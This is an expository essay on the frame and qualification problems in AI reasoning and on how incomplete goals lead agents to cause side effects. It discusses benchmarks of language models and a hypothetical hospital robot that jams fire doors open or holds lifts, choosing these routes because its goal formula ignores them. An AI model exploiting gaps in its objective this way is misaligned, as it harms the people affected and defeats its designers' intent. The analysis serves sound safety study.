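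The author still has to decide what the program may adjust while it minimises abnormality. One of McCarthy's examples has axioms for birds, most of which fly, and for ostriches and penguins, which normally don't. If the program may adjust only what is abnormal and what flies, it gets the expected answers. If it may also adjust which things are birds, ostriches, penguins or canaries, it concludes that there are no birds, because a world without birds has nothing abnormal in it. Adding a named canary and a named ostrich to the facts restores the expected answers. McCarthy's provisional solution, which he found somewhat unsatisfactory, was to state what may vary in a separate "policy" database.

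### The robot that can't use its glue

In 1987, Vladimir Lifschitz found a more serious fault, which appears as soon as one action makes another impossible. In Thielscher's version, Robbie can also glue a block to the table. This is possible exactly when Robbie has glue, the block is on the table with nothing on it, and three abnormality predicates are false: one for whether the block can be moved, one for the gripper and a new one for the glue.

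If Robbie can glue a block down, then doing so leaves the block glued to the table in the resulting state. In the initial state, S0, block A is on the table, A and B are clear, and Robbie has glue. Let S1 be the state after Robbie tries to glue A down. Nothing suggests that anything is wrong in S0, so the program should conclude that Robbie can either move A onto B or glue A down in S0, but can't move A onto B in S1.

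None of these conclusions follows. If nothing is abnormal in S0, the gluing works and A is glued down in S1, where a glued block counts as abnormal. Every model therefore contains at least one abnormality, but not necessarily that one. If something unusual prevents the gluing, A is never glued down and the later abnormality doesn't arise. The table shows four minimal models, assuming the blocks otherwise stay where they are.

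| The only abnormality | Can Robbie move A in S0? | Can Robbie glue A in S0? | Can Robbie move A in S1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A can't be moved in S1 (intended) | yes | yes | no |
| A can't be moved in S0 | no | no | yes |
| The gripper doesn't work in S0 | no | no | yes |
| The glue is unusable in S0 | yes | no | yes |

Each model has exactly one abnormality, so counting abnormalities doesn't help choose between them. Each column contains both a yes and a no, so the program can't conclude that any of the three actions is possible. In Thielscher's words, this "leaves our robot paralyzed". The last three rows are *anomalous models*, which satisfy the axioms and are minimal but contain a fault that nothing caused.

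The same fault appears without glue in Thielscher's 1996 version, in which someone puts a potato in a tailpipe and then tries to start the car. Minimisation allows a model in which the potato can't go in, perhaps because it is too heavy, and the car starts. Researchers working on the frame problem had already met a similar fault in the Yale Shooting problem, in which someone loads a gun, waits and then shoots a turkey. A program that minimises changes has to allow a model in which the gun unloads itself during the wait and the turkey lives.

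### Assuming away only what has no cause

Minimal change had the same defect in the two-switch circuit, where the solution was to consider what causes what. Thielscher's solution to the glue example applies the same idea to abnormalities. In the intended model, A can't be moved because Robbie has just glued it down, while in the others the abnormality has no cause.

Thielscher first turns abnormalities into fluents, so that actions can change them and they persist until something changes them back. A causal relationship like those used for indirect effects connects the glue to the abnormality:

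GluedToTable(x) causes Ab(Movable(x), Glued)

The second argument of Ab now records the reason. If someone frees the block, another relationship removes the abnormality. If Robbie glues A down, moves other blocks and then returns to A, the program still predicts that the move will fail.

The program also needs to allow for faults that no action of the robot has caused, so Thielscher adds a predicate for abnormalities with an outside cause. Two *default rules*, which the program follows as long as nothing contradicts them, then replace the minimisation of Ab:

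- Assume that nothing is abnormal in the initial state.
- Assume that no outside cause makes anything abnormal, or removes an abnormality, in any later state.

In the glue example, the program can apply both rules everywhere without a contradiction. Nothing is abnormal in S0, so Robbie can move A or glue it down. If Robbie glues it, the causal relationship makes A immovable in S1. The abnormality in S1 has a cause and the default rules don't exclude it, so there is no longer a reason to assume that the glue was bad. Thielscher proves that all three expected conclusions follow.

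The repair also handles uncertain outcomes. Suppose that exposing the glue to the air may or may not dry it out. The program concludes that Robbie can glue a block down now, but it does not conclude that Robbie still can after exposing the glue. An older proposal by Yoav Shoham, which postpones abnormalities for as long as possible, gets the original glue example right because the intended abnormality comes last. But it is unreliable when outcomes are uncertain. It would presumably conclude that the exposed glue stays usable, since that avoids an abnormality.

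A theory can also combine the qualification and frame problems without using causal relationships. Kvarnström and Doherty (2000), in *Tackling the Qualification Problem*, use a temporal logic for describing actions, with constraints that state how fluents depend on one another. Kartha (2001), in *A Circumscriptive Formalization of the Qualification Problem*, keeps circumscription but nests one minimisation inside another. Lifschitz's discovery therefore ruled out minimising all abnormalities at once, but not circumscription itself.

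### Impossible actions and actions that go wrong

A jammed gripper stops Robbie from moving a block. Robbie can pick up a slippery block and set off, but the block falls before reaching its destination. Thielscher describes this difference with two terms from Michael Gelfond, Lifschitz and Arkady Rabinov. A *strong qualification* makes the action impossible, while a *weak qualification* leaves it possible but changes its effects, so that some of the usual ones don't happen, unexpected ones do, or both. In McCarthy's example of rowing a boat, missing oars are a strong qualification because nobody can row without them. A leak is usually a weak one, since the passengers can set out and then sink.

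An abnormality predicate for a strong qualification belongs in the axiom for when an action is possible, while one for a weak qualification belongs in the axiom for what the action does, which must also give an alternative outcome. Thielscher's axiom has a slippery block land on the table, and he notes that a fuller version could let it land on another block. For a weak qualification, then, whoever writes the axiom has to foresee the outcome as well as allow for failure, because the catch-all predicate covers unknown causes of the failure but can't describe unknown results.

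The distinction also affects what the program infers after a failure. If Robbie cannot move A onto B, the axiom for moving implies that either A is immovable or the gripper is faulty. An author who knows that the blocks are well made can rank a faulty gripper as the more likely cause. Thielscher also allows for *accidents*, which are failures that don't normally recur. If Robbie drops a block once, the program assumes an accident and predicts that a second attempt will work, but if Robbie drops it again, the program concludes that something is wrong with the block.

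These explanations are limited by the author's choice of predicates. Suppose a child is holding a hand over block B. No block is on B, so the program classifies B as clear, and when the move fails it attributes the failure to A or the gripper. It will then predict that Robbie will have trouble placing A, or any block, anywhere, although the obstacle is at B. Thielscher's 1996 theory partly allows for such cases by classifying a failure as "miraculous" if none of the abnormalities represented in the program can explain it. But the program draws that conclusion only as a last resort, so it would still treat the gripper as the suspected cause until something ruled that out.

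### The narrow and wide readings

Researchers disagree about which conditions the qualification problem covers. Ginsberg and Smith, who set out their approach in *Possible Worlds and the Qualification Problem* (1987), want the program to derive an action's conditions from constraints on the world. They object to catch-all predicates because somebody must still write rules for when an action is disabled, and these rules have to anticipate the action's indirect effects.

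An example with blocks on a floor shows why the exceptions to a rule can't all be listed in advance. A natural rule is that a block can't move to a place where there is another block. But if a rod joins blocks A and B like a dumbbell, a robot can move A to where B is, because B moves along with it. The rule therefore needs an exception for connected blocks. If a third block, C, is where B would have to go, neither B nor A can move, so the exception needs its own exception. The number of disabled moves also grows with the number of blocks. With n separate blocks, each has n − 1 occupied places it can't move to, which makes 9,900 disabled moves for 100 blocks.

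In Ginsberg and Smith's method, the program works out the state that the action would produce while ignoring the constraints marked as able to block it, then checks whether that state violates any of them. Moving A in the dumbbell example produces a state with every block in a different place, so the action is possible. With C in the way, two blocks would end up in the same place, so the action is impossible. Nobody has to write a rule about rods, and Ginsberg and Smith show that confirming that nothing blocks an action takes essentially no extra computation. They acknowledge that a constraint doesn't explain why the action fails or predict what happens if the robot tries it anyway. The blocks might collide and stop, or one of them might break. Predicting that would take a more detailed description, perhaps in terms of forces.

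Thielscher attributes the same narrow view to Fangzhen Lin and Raymond Reiter, who wrote about state constraints in 1994. McCain and Turner also use the word "qualification" for constraints, such as their law that prevents anyone from painting a second block yellow.

Thielscher objects that conditions derived from constraints are ordinary preconditions, which must be provably true in a correct plan, whereas McCarthy meant conditions that an agent may assume by default. This is a fair account of McCarthy, who wrote about events that nobody has thought of and that no constraint mentions. The objection seems to fit Ginsberg and Smith less well. Their program treats an action as possible unless the resulting state violates a constraint, so it doesn't require proof that the tailpipe is clear if its description doesn't mention a potato. They acknowledge that they leave out unforeseen obstacles.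 The narrow reading gives an author a shorter way to write down known obstacles, and the wide reading also covers what an agent should do about unknown ones.

### What a default buys

A default lets an agent plan without a guarantee that the plan will work. In *Addressing the Qualification Problem in FLUX*, Martin and Thielscher added such defaults to a programming language for robots. Their system plans as if actions will succeed normally. When one fails, it reconsiders its assumptions and tries to recover.

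A program that doesn't have to check the tailpipe may still have to consider whether it is blocked, so the default saves less work than it seems to. According to Thielscher, Charles Elkan's *On Solving the Qualification Problem* (1995), a paper for a symposium at Stanford, holds that the problem has an important computational side as well as a representational one, and that an efficient agent shouldn't even consider possible obstacles unless something it knows points to one. Thielscher agrees and shows that his own theory falls short of this. He can shorten the axiom for moving a block by replacing its abnormality conditions with a single one, "this action is normal", which the program assumes by default. But before the program can use the default, it has to make sure that nothing contradicts it, and a standard theorem prover does that by going through the possible abnormalities and excluding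 each of them. He suggests that a different, perhaps parallel, kind of computation would be needed, but doesn't pursue the idea.

How safe a default is depends on what kind of assumption it expresses, and McCarthy lists several. A default can be a convention between people. If a customer orders a cage for a bird and the builder leaves off the top, the customer can refuse to pay without having said that the bird flies. If the bird is a penguin, the customer should have said so. This convention would work even if most birds couldn't fly. A default can also express a policy, as in "the meeting will be on Wednesday unless another decision is explicitly made", so instructions, like descriptions, can have open-ended exceptions. Robots mostly need a third kind of default, a guess about the world.

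Several assumptions can each be reasonable even when at least one of them is probably wrong. If a thousand independent obstacles could each stop an action, and each has one chance in a thousand of being present, a program can reasonably assume that any particular one is absent. But the chance that at least one is present is about 63%, and a program that assumes they are all absent will still predict success. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox, because each ticket will almost certainly lose although one of them will win. Numerical probabilities would avoid the mistake if they were known. McCarthy replied that people often don't know them, and that probability theory normally requires a list of all the possibilities first. With circumscription, an author can add a new kind of case without changing the existing axioms.

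McCarthy describes common-sense rules as "open ended about what might prevent the expected behavior", and a catch-all predicate allows for obstacles that nobody has named. But the predicate doesn't specify which facts are obstacles. Somebody has to add that information through formulas like the one connecting glue to immovability. If the author leaves out that formula and the matching causal relationship, the program will plan to glue A to the table and then move it onto B. When the move fails, the program will treat the block or the gripper as the likely cause, and nothing in its axioms will connect the failure to the glue.

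## Do problems about describing actions carry over to writing goals, even for agents that learn?

If an author leaves out the axiom about Robbie's glue, a failed prediction shows that something is missing. An omission from a goal can't be found this way, because a goal doesn't predict anything. The hospital robot's formula expresses what somebody wants, so no event in the hospital can show that it is factually wrong.

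This is one reason to doubt that the two problems carry over from descriptions to goals. Another is that the problems arose in programs that had only the information an author had written down, whereas many current agents learn from experience.

### "And nothing else changes"

Software engineers met the frame problem in program specifications, which are closer to goals than to descriptions. A specification usually gives a *precondition*, which must be true before a procedure runs, and a *postcondition*, which must be true afterwards. A programmer then writes code to match. If a hospital's specification for discharging a patient requires only that the patient's bed is free afterwards, code that empties every bed in the hospital meets it.

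Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1993), in *"And nothing else"*, gave examples of specifications in this style that become long, cumbersome and hard to change. They traced the problem to the lack of a way to state that a procedure "changes nothing else (unless otherwise explicitly stated)". The problem is worst in object-oriented programs, where a specification for one class also applies to more specialised classes. For example, someone specifying a general patient record would have to rule out changes to fields that a colleague adds years later. They connected these difficulties to the frame problem.

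A proof and a specification can both omit a statement of what stays the same, but the consequences differ. McCarthy and Hayes couldn't prove that the call would go through without the premise that the telephone stays in the room. If a specification doesn't say that the other beds stay as they are, code that empties them would still meet the specification. Human programmers don't write such code, because they can guess what the hospital wants, but a program that searches for any code that meets the specification could return it.

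One reply is to infer the missing clauses instead of writing them by hand. The method in Meyer (2015), *Framing the frame problem (new paper)*, infers from the postcondition what a procedure may change, then computes what the code really changes. This is easier for software than for a hospital, since a program has a definite set of variables. Even in software, though, "nothing else changes" can be too strict. If the database also keeps a count of free beds, discharging a patient has to change the count, although the postcondition doesn't mention it. Whoever writes the specification then has to permit the indirect changes without permitting all changes, which is the ramification problem again.

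### The objective interpretation problem

Klassen and McIlraith (2021), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, group incomplete objectives for planning programs with the frame and qualification problems. In each case, a person states only part of what is needed, and a program has to fill in the rest systematically and in line with common sense. The usual remedy is to minimise something, such as the number of changes. They describe avoiding side effects as one aspect of an *objective interpretation problem*. They don't define the term formally, but it seems to mean working out what the person wants from an incomplete statement of it.

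The comparison between describing actions and writing goals holds up well in that both involve an open-ended list, and the author can write down only some of it. It holds less well for the consequences of what the author leaves out.

| | Describing an action | Writing a goal |
|---|---|---|
| What the author leaves out | An indirect effect, or a condition that can stop the action | A requirement about some effect, or an exception to a rule |
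| What the program does about it | Assumes that nothing else changes and nothing is wrong | Treats all runs that satisfy the formula as equally good |
| How the mistake comes to light | The outcome differs from the prediction | Somebody objects to the outcome |

In an action theory, minimal change is a guess about the world that is usually right, because most actions leave most things alone. When it is written into a goal, it becomes a request that the agent leave things alone, which the person writing the goal may not want. Klassen and McIlraith recommend minimal change only as a conservative stance for an agent that has no better information, and they have worked out how a planner could follow it.

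Side effects also differ from ramifications. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) defines a side effect as any change in the real world that carrying out a plan causes and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. Whether a change is a side effect therefore depends on the goal, whereas whether it is a ramification depends on how the action is described. If the hospital robot opens a fire door on its way to the ward, the open door is a direct effect of the action "open the door", but it is still a side effect because the goal doesn't ask for it. When someone flips a switch to light a room, the light is a ramification but not a side effect, because it is the goal. The ramification problem therefore covers only some of the effects that a goal's author has to consider, since direct effects, which may be explicit in the model, can also be side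 effects.

The qualification problem concerns the conditions that can stop an action. When writing goals, the counterpart of such a condition is an exception to a rule. For example, "Never enter a restricted area" probably has exceptions, such as when a fire officer orders the robot to leave through the isolation unit.

### Six ways to write an incomplete goal

Klassen and colleagues list six situations in which a person may write a goal that omits something. The last column of the table groups these situations by the source of the omission, which Klassen and colleagues don't do. The hospital examples are made up.

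| | What goes wrong | Hospital example | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model is accurate, but the author doesn't realise that some effect is possible | Nobody considers that the robot could catch a drip line | Ignorance of the world |
| 2 | The author misunderstands what the model's terms refer to | The author thinks that *restricted* includes the lobby of the isolation unit, and it doesn't | Vocabulary |
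| 3 | The author doesn't know all the terms in the model | The model has a term for waking a patient, but the author has never come across it | Vocabulary |
| 4 | The model has no term for the effect | There is no proposition for a flooded corridor | Vocabulary |
| 5 | The model wrongly shows the effect as impossible, and the author relies on that | In the model, drip stands can't fall over | Ignorance of the world |
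| 6 | The author expects the system to fill the gaps sensibly, as a person would | A nurse types "take this to ward 6" and assumes that the robot will be quiet about it | Expecting common sense |

A term is missing only in the fourth situation. In the second and third, the term exists but the author can't use it properly, so better documentation might help. In the fifth, adding a clause about drip stands may not help even an author who distrusts the model, because the planner searches for a plan that works in the model, where every plan satisfies the clause.

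Klassen and colleagues argue that learned models make several of these situations more likely. In the past, the same person often wrote both the model and the goal. The model contained little beyond what the task needed, and writing it forced the person to think about that part of the world. Someone who receives a model learned from data has not done that thinking. Automatic translation from everyday language may also encourage people to expect common sense from the system.

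A learned model can help as well. A model meant for general use may have a very large vocabulary, so it may be able to represent a broken vase even though nobody planning a delivery thought of vases. A planner can then at least detect that the vase will break. Klassen and colleagues conclude that researchers should train models to predict more effects than any particular objective needs.

### The objection from learning

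The main objection to the analogy is that a reinforcement learner has no list of effects and doesn't need one. If the robot drives into a drip stand, the stand falls over whether or not anyone has written an axiom about drip stands, and the robot observes the result. Nobody has to tell it about frozen locks either, because it finds out when the door doesn't open. The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour could arise without any internal description of it. On this view, the ramification and qualification problems came from writing knowledge by hand, and they disappear when the agent learns from experience.

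This is largely right about prediction. But Brooks's stronger suggestion, that an agent could do without a model, conflicts with a recent theorem about the kind of goal discussed here.

### Competent agents contain a model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent competent at a broad enough class of temporal goals must have learned to predict its environment, whatever its design or training. They do this by showing how to extract the predictions from the agent's choices.

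The environment in the theorem is a Markov decision process without rewards. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent observes the whole state and follows a deterministic policy.

The goals are formulas of linear temporal logic made of steps. In each step, the agent must bring about one of a given set of states or state-action pairs now, at the next moment or eventually. A goal of *depth* n can put up to n steps in order. It can also offer alternatives joined by "or". For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine through a fixed sequence of actions, or find an engineer and report the fault.

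The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a failure rate δ, which means that for every goal of depth n or less, its satisfaction probability is at least (1 − δ) times the best that any policy could achieve. Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Then someone who can only give the agent goals and watch what it does can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

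|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which one it pursues. Suppose we want to know how often a sticky door opens when the robot pushes it. We ask the robot to push the door 100 times and let it choose between the targets "it opens at most k times" and "it opens more than k times". A competent robot picks whichever is more likely. If it switches from the second target to the first as k goes from 29 to 30, the door opens on about 30% of pushes, and the robot's policy must contain that information.

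The bound gets tighter as the agent handles deeper goals or fails less. If an agent manages goals of depth 101 at least half as well as possible (δ = 0.5), the error is at most 0.1 for a transition with probability 0.5, and at most about 0.02 for one with probability 0.01. The second bound is twice the probability itself, so the agent could be unaware that the transition ever happens and still satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues point out that any agent with a non-zero failure rate or a limited goal depth may be ignorant of some rare transitions. Examples could include a drip stand toppling on one pass in a hundred or a potato blocking a tailpipe.

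They also prove that an agent concerned only with the next state needs no model. For agents that plan further ahead, they tested the extraction method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition on the failure rate. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and their error fell as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem gives.

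A hospital meets few of the conditions. Robots don't observe all of it, and its transition probabilities change when a ward moves. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, which excludes any world where something can break permanently. Permanent damage is presumably the kind of side effect that people most want to avoid. Richens and colleagues list the openness of real-world systems among the reasons that learning an accurate model is hard.

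The theorem also requires the agent to be competent at goals about everything in its environment, because the steps in those goals can pick out any set of states. A robot trained only on goals about *delivered*, *docked* and *restricted* doesn't meet that condition. It may need to predict drip stands when they block its way, but the theorem doesn't imply that it can predict what happens to them after it has passed.

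In the two-switch circuit, an author had to supply the direction of influence, but Richens and colleagues note that an agent can be optimal for every goal in their class without knowing which of two simultaneous facts influences the other. According to an earlier result by Richens and Everitt, the agent does need that knowledge to cope with changes in the environment itself. An agent might therefore handle the light well only until someone rewires the circuit.

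However, even if an agent satisfies every condition and knows all the probabilities, its model does not indicate which goals the hospital prefers. The model works equally well for "eventually the drip stand is upright" and "eventually the drip stand is on the floor", and both are in the class of goals at which the agent must be competent.

### Indirect effects in closed puzzles

The theorem concerns what competent agents must know. Finding out how much current systems know takes experiments. Most of these experiments use language models, which many people expect to supply the common sense that logical programs lacked.

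*ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest test of ramifications. It uses English descriptions of eight standard planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks and delivering crates by truck. Some of the descriptions include added facts that change only indirectly. For example, a block is "clear" if no other block is on it, and "stable" if it is clear and on the table, so removing one block can make another stable through two steps of inference. The longest chains have four steps. The models had to predict the result of 1, 10 or 19 actions, either by listing the facts or by judging a statement true or false. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers to questions with ramifications.

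| Number of actions | GPT-4o, listing | o1-preview, listing | GPT-4o, true or false | o1-preview, true or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 25 | 81 | 86 |
| 10 | 0 | 23 | 57 | 79 |
| 19 | 0 | 8 | 57 | 71 |

Overall, o1-preview got 7 of the 38 listing questions right (18.4%). The sample is small, and a single omitted fact makes a list wrong. GPT-4o often left the indirect facts out entirely, even though the description explained them. Handa and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised the original puzzles, which don't contain those facts. Without ramifications, GPT-4o did much better at predicting effects, scoring 76% to 83% on the listing questions. On listing questions about which actions were possible, it scored only 27% to 42%.

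Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, showed that a simple procedure can help a great deal. Instead of asking the model for an answer in one go, they prompted it separately after each action to update a description of the whole state. In a delivery puzzle called Mystery, this raised DeepSeek-V3's score for predicting effects from 52% to 100%. But on one task in a puzzle about visiting locations, it reduced GPT-4o's score from 80% to 53%. They also found so many wrong answers in the key to *ActionReasoningBench* that they suspected a systematic fault, and they corrected those they could identify. These errors make the figures from 2024 less reliable, although they would hardly explain a score of zero.

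Wu and Liu match the remaining errors to the classical problems. When a model moves a block onto the table, for instance, it may fail to infer that the block that was under it is now clear, which they relate to the ramification problem. They relate ignoring preconditions stated in the prompt, and inventing extra ones, to the qualification problem. This seems a loose use of the term, because the model has failed to apply the complete list of preconditions in the prompt, whereas McCarthy's problem was that no complete list exists.

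Newer models have mostly overcome the difficulties of closed puzzles. *PlanBench* is a set of planning tasks in which a model has to find the actions itself, which it can't do reliably without predicting their effects. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash solved 97% on average across four of these puzzles, with or without help from a formal planner. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone, but with the planner it solved every problem in three of the puzzles and more than 90% in the fourth. It would therefore be unwise to assume that language models will fail to apply rules that somebody has already written down.

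### Preconditions that nobody states

Real instructions don't state the rules they depend on. In early 2026, a Mastodon user's question spread widely online: I want to wash my car, and the car wash is 50 metres away, so should I walk or drive? The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts that many of the 943 comments on one discussion site were about prerequisites people take for granted, and that commenters brought up the frame problem. The example is closer to the qualification problem, since the car's presence is a condition no one would think to write down.

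*The Model Says Walk* (March 2026) tested seven models on this question and two similar ones. Six of the models preferred walking in all six wordings of the car-wash question, and together they answered only 9 of 108 prompts correctly. Varying the distance showed why they failed. A longer distance should make a model lean more towards driving to a coffee shop and make no difference for the car wash, but distance affected both answers in much the same way. The purpose of the trip made the models somewhat more inclined to drive, but it didn't determine their answers.

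One question is limited evidence. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, August 2026) tested 14 models on 100 scenarios of this type. It paired each scenario with a version in which the hidden condition doesn't apply, to catch models that give the cautious answer regardless. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, did worse on these versions by 13 to 29 percentage points. Two others tended to overlook the condition when it did apply. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, was the only model that had answered the car wash question correctly in March.

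According to Li and colleagues, the models have information about the condition but fail to use it. In the two models whose internals they could inspect, a simple classifier predicted from the internal state whether the condition applied, with 88% accuracy in one and 94.5% in the other. The classifier may have picked up differences in wording rather than the condition itself, so a second experiment is more informative. Li and colleagues copied a model's internal state after it had processed an explicit statement of the condition into a run without that statement. In Qwen3-14B, this multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting one by about 600. In GPT-OSS-20B, it had almost no effect. The diagnosis is therefore convincing for Qwen3-14B, but it remains unclear what the classifier detected in GPT-OSS-20B.

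They also tried prompting the model to list the preconditions before answering. This improved the answers very little where a hidden condition applied, and where none applied it made the models far more likely to act as if one did. Longer reasoning had a similar effect. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each gave the expected answer in at most 22% of the scenarios without a condition. Because four models from four companies disagreed with the answer key so often, the key may need rechecking. If the result stands, it resembles the qualification problem, in which a driver who considers everything that might be blocking the tailpipe never sets off.

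Those models are older than GPT-6, but two tests include newer ones. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents one of these tests, which uses multiple-choice questions about first-person videos of kitchens, factories and other settings. GPT-6-astra scored 46% on whether an action's preconditions were met and 40% on its effects, compared with 41% and 36% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These scores depend on visual recognition as well as causal knowledge, and Lu and colleagues deliberately chose the hardest cases. Training a much smaller model on a million examples produced in the same way as the questions raised its scores from 39% to 48% on preconditions and from 33% to 45% on effects. That suggests that a good part of the shortfall in scores comes from a lack of suitable training data.

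The other test, *CivWorldBench* (October 2026), uses simulated societies of many agents. Someone changes one thing in the simulation, and the model has to predict what follows. Most models predicted better than chance whether a quantity would go up or down. But nearly all of them predicted how far it would move less accurately than the frame assumption, a rule that always predicts no effect. They did worse because they overreacted to the change.

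### Predicting an effect and judging it

Scores like these have risen quickly and will probably keep rising. Suppose they reach 100% and the hospital robot can predict every consequence of every route it might take. It predicts that taking the service corridor will wake four patients. It also predicts that its wheels will wear the floor slightly, that the air in the corridor will move, that a porter will step aside, and thousands of other effects. Its formula still has only three propositions, and none of them describes any of these effects.

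So an omission can be a failure to predict, where nobody foresaw the effect or the obstacle, or a failure to judge, where nobody has decided whether the effect matters or whether the circumstances justify an exception. Learning can deal with failures to predict, at least for events that are common enough to learn about. But judging depends on what the author wants, which an agent can't learn from data about corridors and drip stands.

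We can tell them apart by asking whether a perfect forecast would fill the gap. In the first and fifth of the six situations, it nearly would. Once shown that the robot will catch the drip line, the author can add a clause. But a forecast with thousands of entries is too long for anyone to read, so something has to select which entries to show, and that selection is itself a judgement about which effects matter. In the fourth situation, a forecast helps only if the agent's model can represent floods and the author can then refer to them in the goal. In the sixth, a forecast would not help, because the nurse already knew that robots make noise and expected this one to care.

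Exceptions work the same way. Suppose that a fire alarm sounds while the robot is in the public corridor, and that it can clear the way for patients' beds only by backing into the isolation unit, which the formula forbids. With a perfect model of its surroundings, the robot can predict exactly what will happen if it goes in or stays. But it can't learn from that model whether the formula's author would have wanted an exception, because the model covers things like fires and corridors, not the author's wishes.

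An agent could learn what people want, but what it learns affects its behavior only if its objective gives those preferences some weight. A language model trained on text about hospitals can surely predict that a night nurse will object if the robot wakes the ward, but F(delivered ∧ F docked) ∧ G ¬restricted gives that objection no weight. A designer can add learned preferences to the objective, much as Klassen and colleagues propose adding knowledge of typical human preferences and social norms to the goals that people write. This may well be the best prospect for the sixth situation, but somebody then has to decide whose preferences to include and what to do when they conflict. Klassen and McIlraith observe that whether a side effect counts as negative often depends on who is affected. For example, a patient whom the robot wakes at three in the morning may be annoyed, while the doctor who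 was about to examine that patient may be grateful.

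## What does an agent do with effects that its formula never mentions?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer could add a penalty for that, but the robot might also short-circuit a socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to find and penalise every such disruption. The paper notes in a footnote that this seems related to the frame problem. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a 2017 collection of small test environments, turned the example into a puzzle game in which the agent can push a box into a position where it is permanently stuck.

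Amodei and colleagues write that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" over the other aspects, and that an agent might then cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage at its task. They put both points tentatively, but both follow from the definition of an agent that maximises the probability of satisfying a formula.

### Behaviours that score the same

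Alur and colleagues supply the definition but don't draw these consequences from it. Under the definition, a policy's score depends only on how likely the policy is to produce each trace, so two policies with the same distribution over traces have the same satisfaction probability, whatever else they do. Suppose a drip stand is in the middle of the public corridor. The hospital robot can pass it on the left, where there is room, or on the right, where it knocks the stand over. The label for that step is { } either way, so the two policies get the same score and the formula gives the robot no reason to go left.

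Policies with different traces also tie if they are equally likely to satisfy the formula. At the extreme, once the robot has entered a restricted area, its probability of satisfying the formula is 0 whatever it does next. All policies then tie, so the robot has no reason to leave.

Something other than the formula has to break these ties, such as the order in which the software lists the actions. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, need such a rule for their mathematical model of agents that pursue a fixed objective. They number all possible probability distributions over outcomes, and the agent picks the lowest-numbered of the best ones. This rule makes the agent's choice definite, but it doesn't protect the drip stand.

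If a harmful effect raises the probability of satisfying the formula at all, the agent prefers the policy that causes the harm. The size of the harm doesn't affect this probability, so it can't outweigh even a very small gain. The same is true of other objectives that leave out harmful effects. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that minimises travel time. Its best policy is to drive fast through puddles, even if that soaks pedestrians.

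If two runs have the same trace, every formula over the same vocabulary, however long, has the same truth value on both, because the operators only combine truth values that come from the labels. So no formula built from *delivered*, *docked* and *restricted* can forbid the robot from passing on the right, where it knocks over the drip stand, while allowing it to pass on the left.

The author has to change the labels instead. One way is to add a proposition for "the drip stand has fallen" and a way to detect it. Another is to extend the restricted area to the right-hand side of the corridor, but this stops working if somebody moves the stand.

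### The fire door, the lift and the long ramp

Suppose the ward is one floor up and the robot has three ways to get there. The numbers are made up.

- The *door route* leads through a fire door to a short ramp. The door normally closes by itself to keep smoke out of the ward. The robot pushes it back so far that it jams open, which keeps the way home clear. It completes the task with probability 0.98.
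- On the *lift route*, the robot takes the staff lift and holds it at the ward until it has handed over the medicine, so the staff can't use the lift. The probability is 0.97.
- The *long route* goes up a ramp on the far side of the building and does neither of these things. The robot sometimes gets stuck there, and the probability is 0.95.

With the original formula, the robot takes the door route. When the hospital complains, the author introduces a proposition *wedged*, which is true when the fire door is jammed open, and adds the clause G ¬wedged to the formula. After a second complaint, the author does the same for the lift.

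| Goal | Door route | Lift route | Long route | The robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | the door route |
| With G ¬wedged | 0 | 0.97 | 0.95 | the lift route |
| With G ¬wedged ∧ G ¬lift_held | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | the long route |

A clause that forbids the wedged door lowers the door route's score to 0 but doesn't change the other two scores. The robot then takes the better of the other two options, which moves the problem to the lift, because each clause protects only the thing it names.

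The robot takes the long route because it is the best one left, and still nothing in the formula marks it as harmless. If another route with a probability of 0.96 ran past a sleep clinic, the robot would take that one after the second patch. In general, the formula's author has to exclude every harmful policy that scores higher than the best harmless one, and any that tie with it unless the tie-breaking rule favors the harmless one. This example has only two such policies, but in a real hospital a policy also includes the robot's speed, its timing and how it handles each door, and nobody knows how many harmful combinations score above 0.95.

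A trained robot would follow this pattern less exactly. It would need about 2,000 trips on each route to tell a 98% success rate from a 97% one with reasonable confidence, so it might use the lift and leave the fire door alone for a long time. Better training would remove the door's accidental protection. Marklund and colleagues make a related argument about catastrophes: under the conditions of their model, random or simple behaviour is safe, and the danger comes from an agent that is very good at pursuing a flawed objective. They also note that most recorded cases of agents exploiting such flaws have been benign.

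### From a wedged door to a delayed operation

The wedged door still has effects after the robot returns to its dock. Suppose someone burns toast in the staff kitchen. The smoke drifts through the open fire door onto the ward and sets off the alarm. The alarm sends the lifts to the ground floor and keeps them there, so a patient due in the operating theatre has to wait. Throughout, the label is {docked}, and the run satisfies the original formula.

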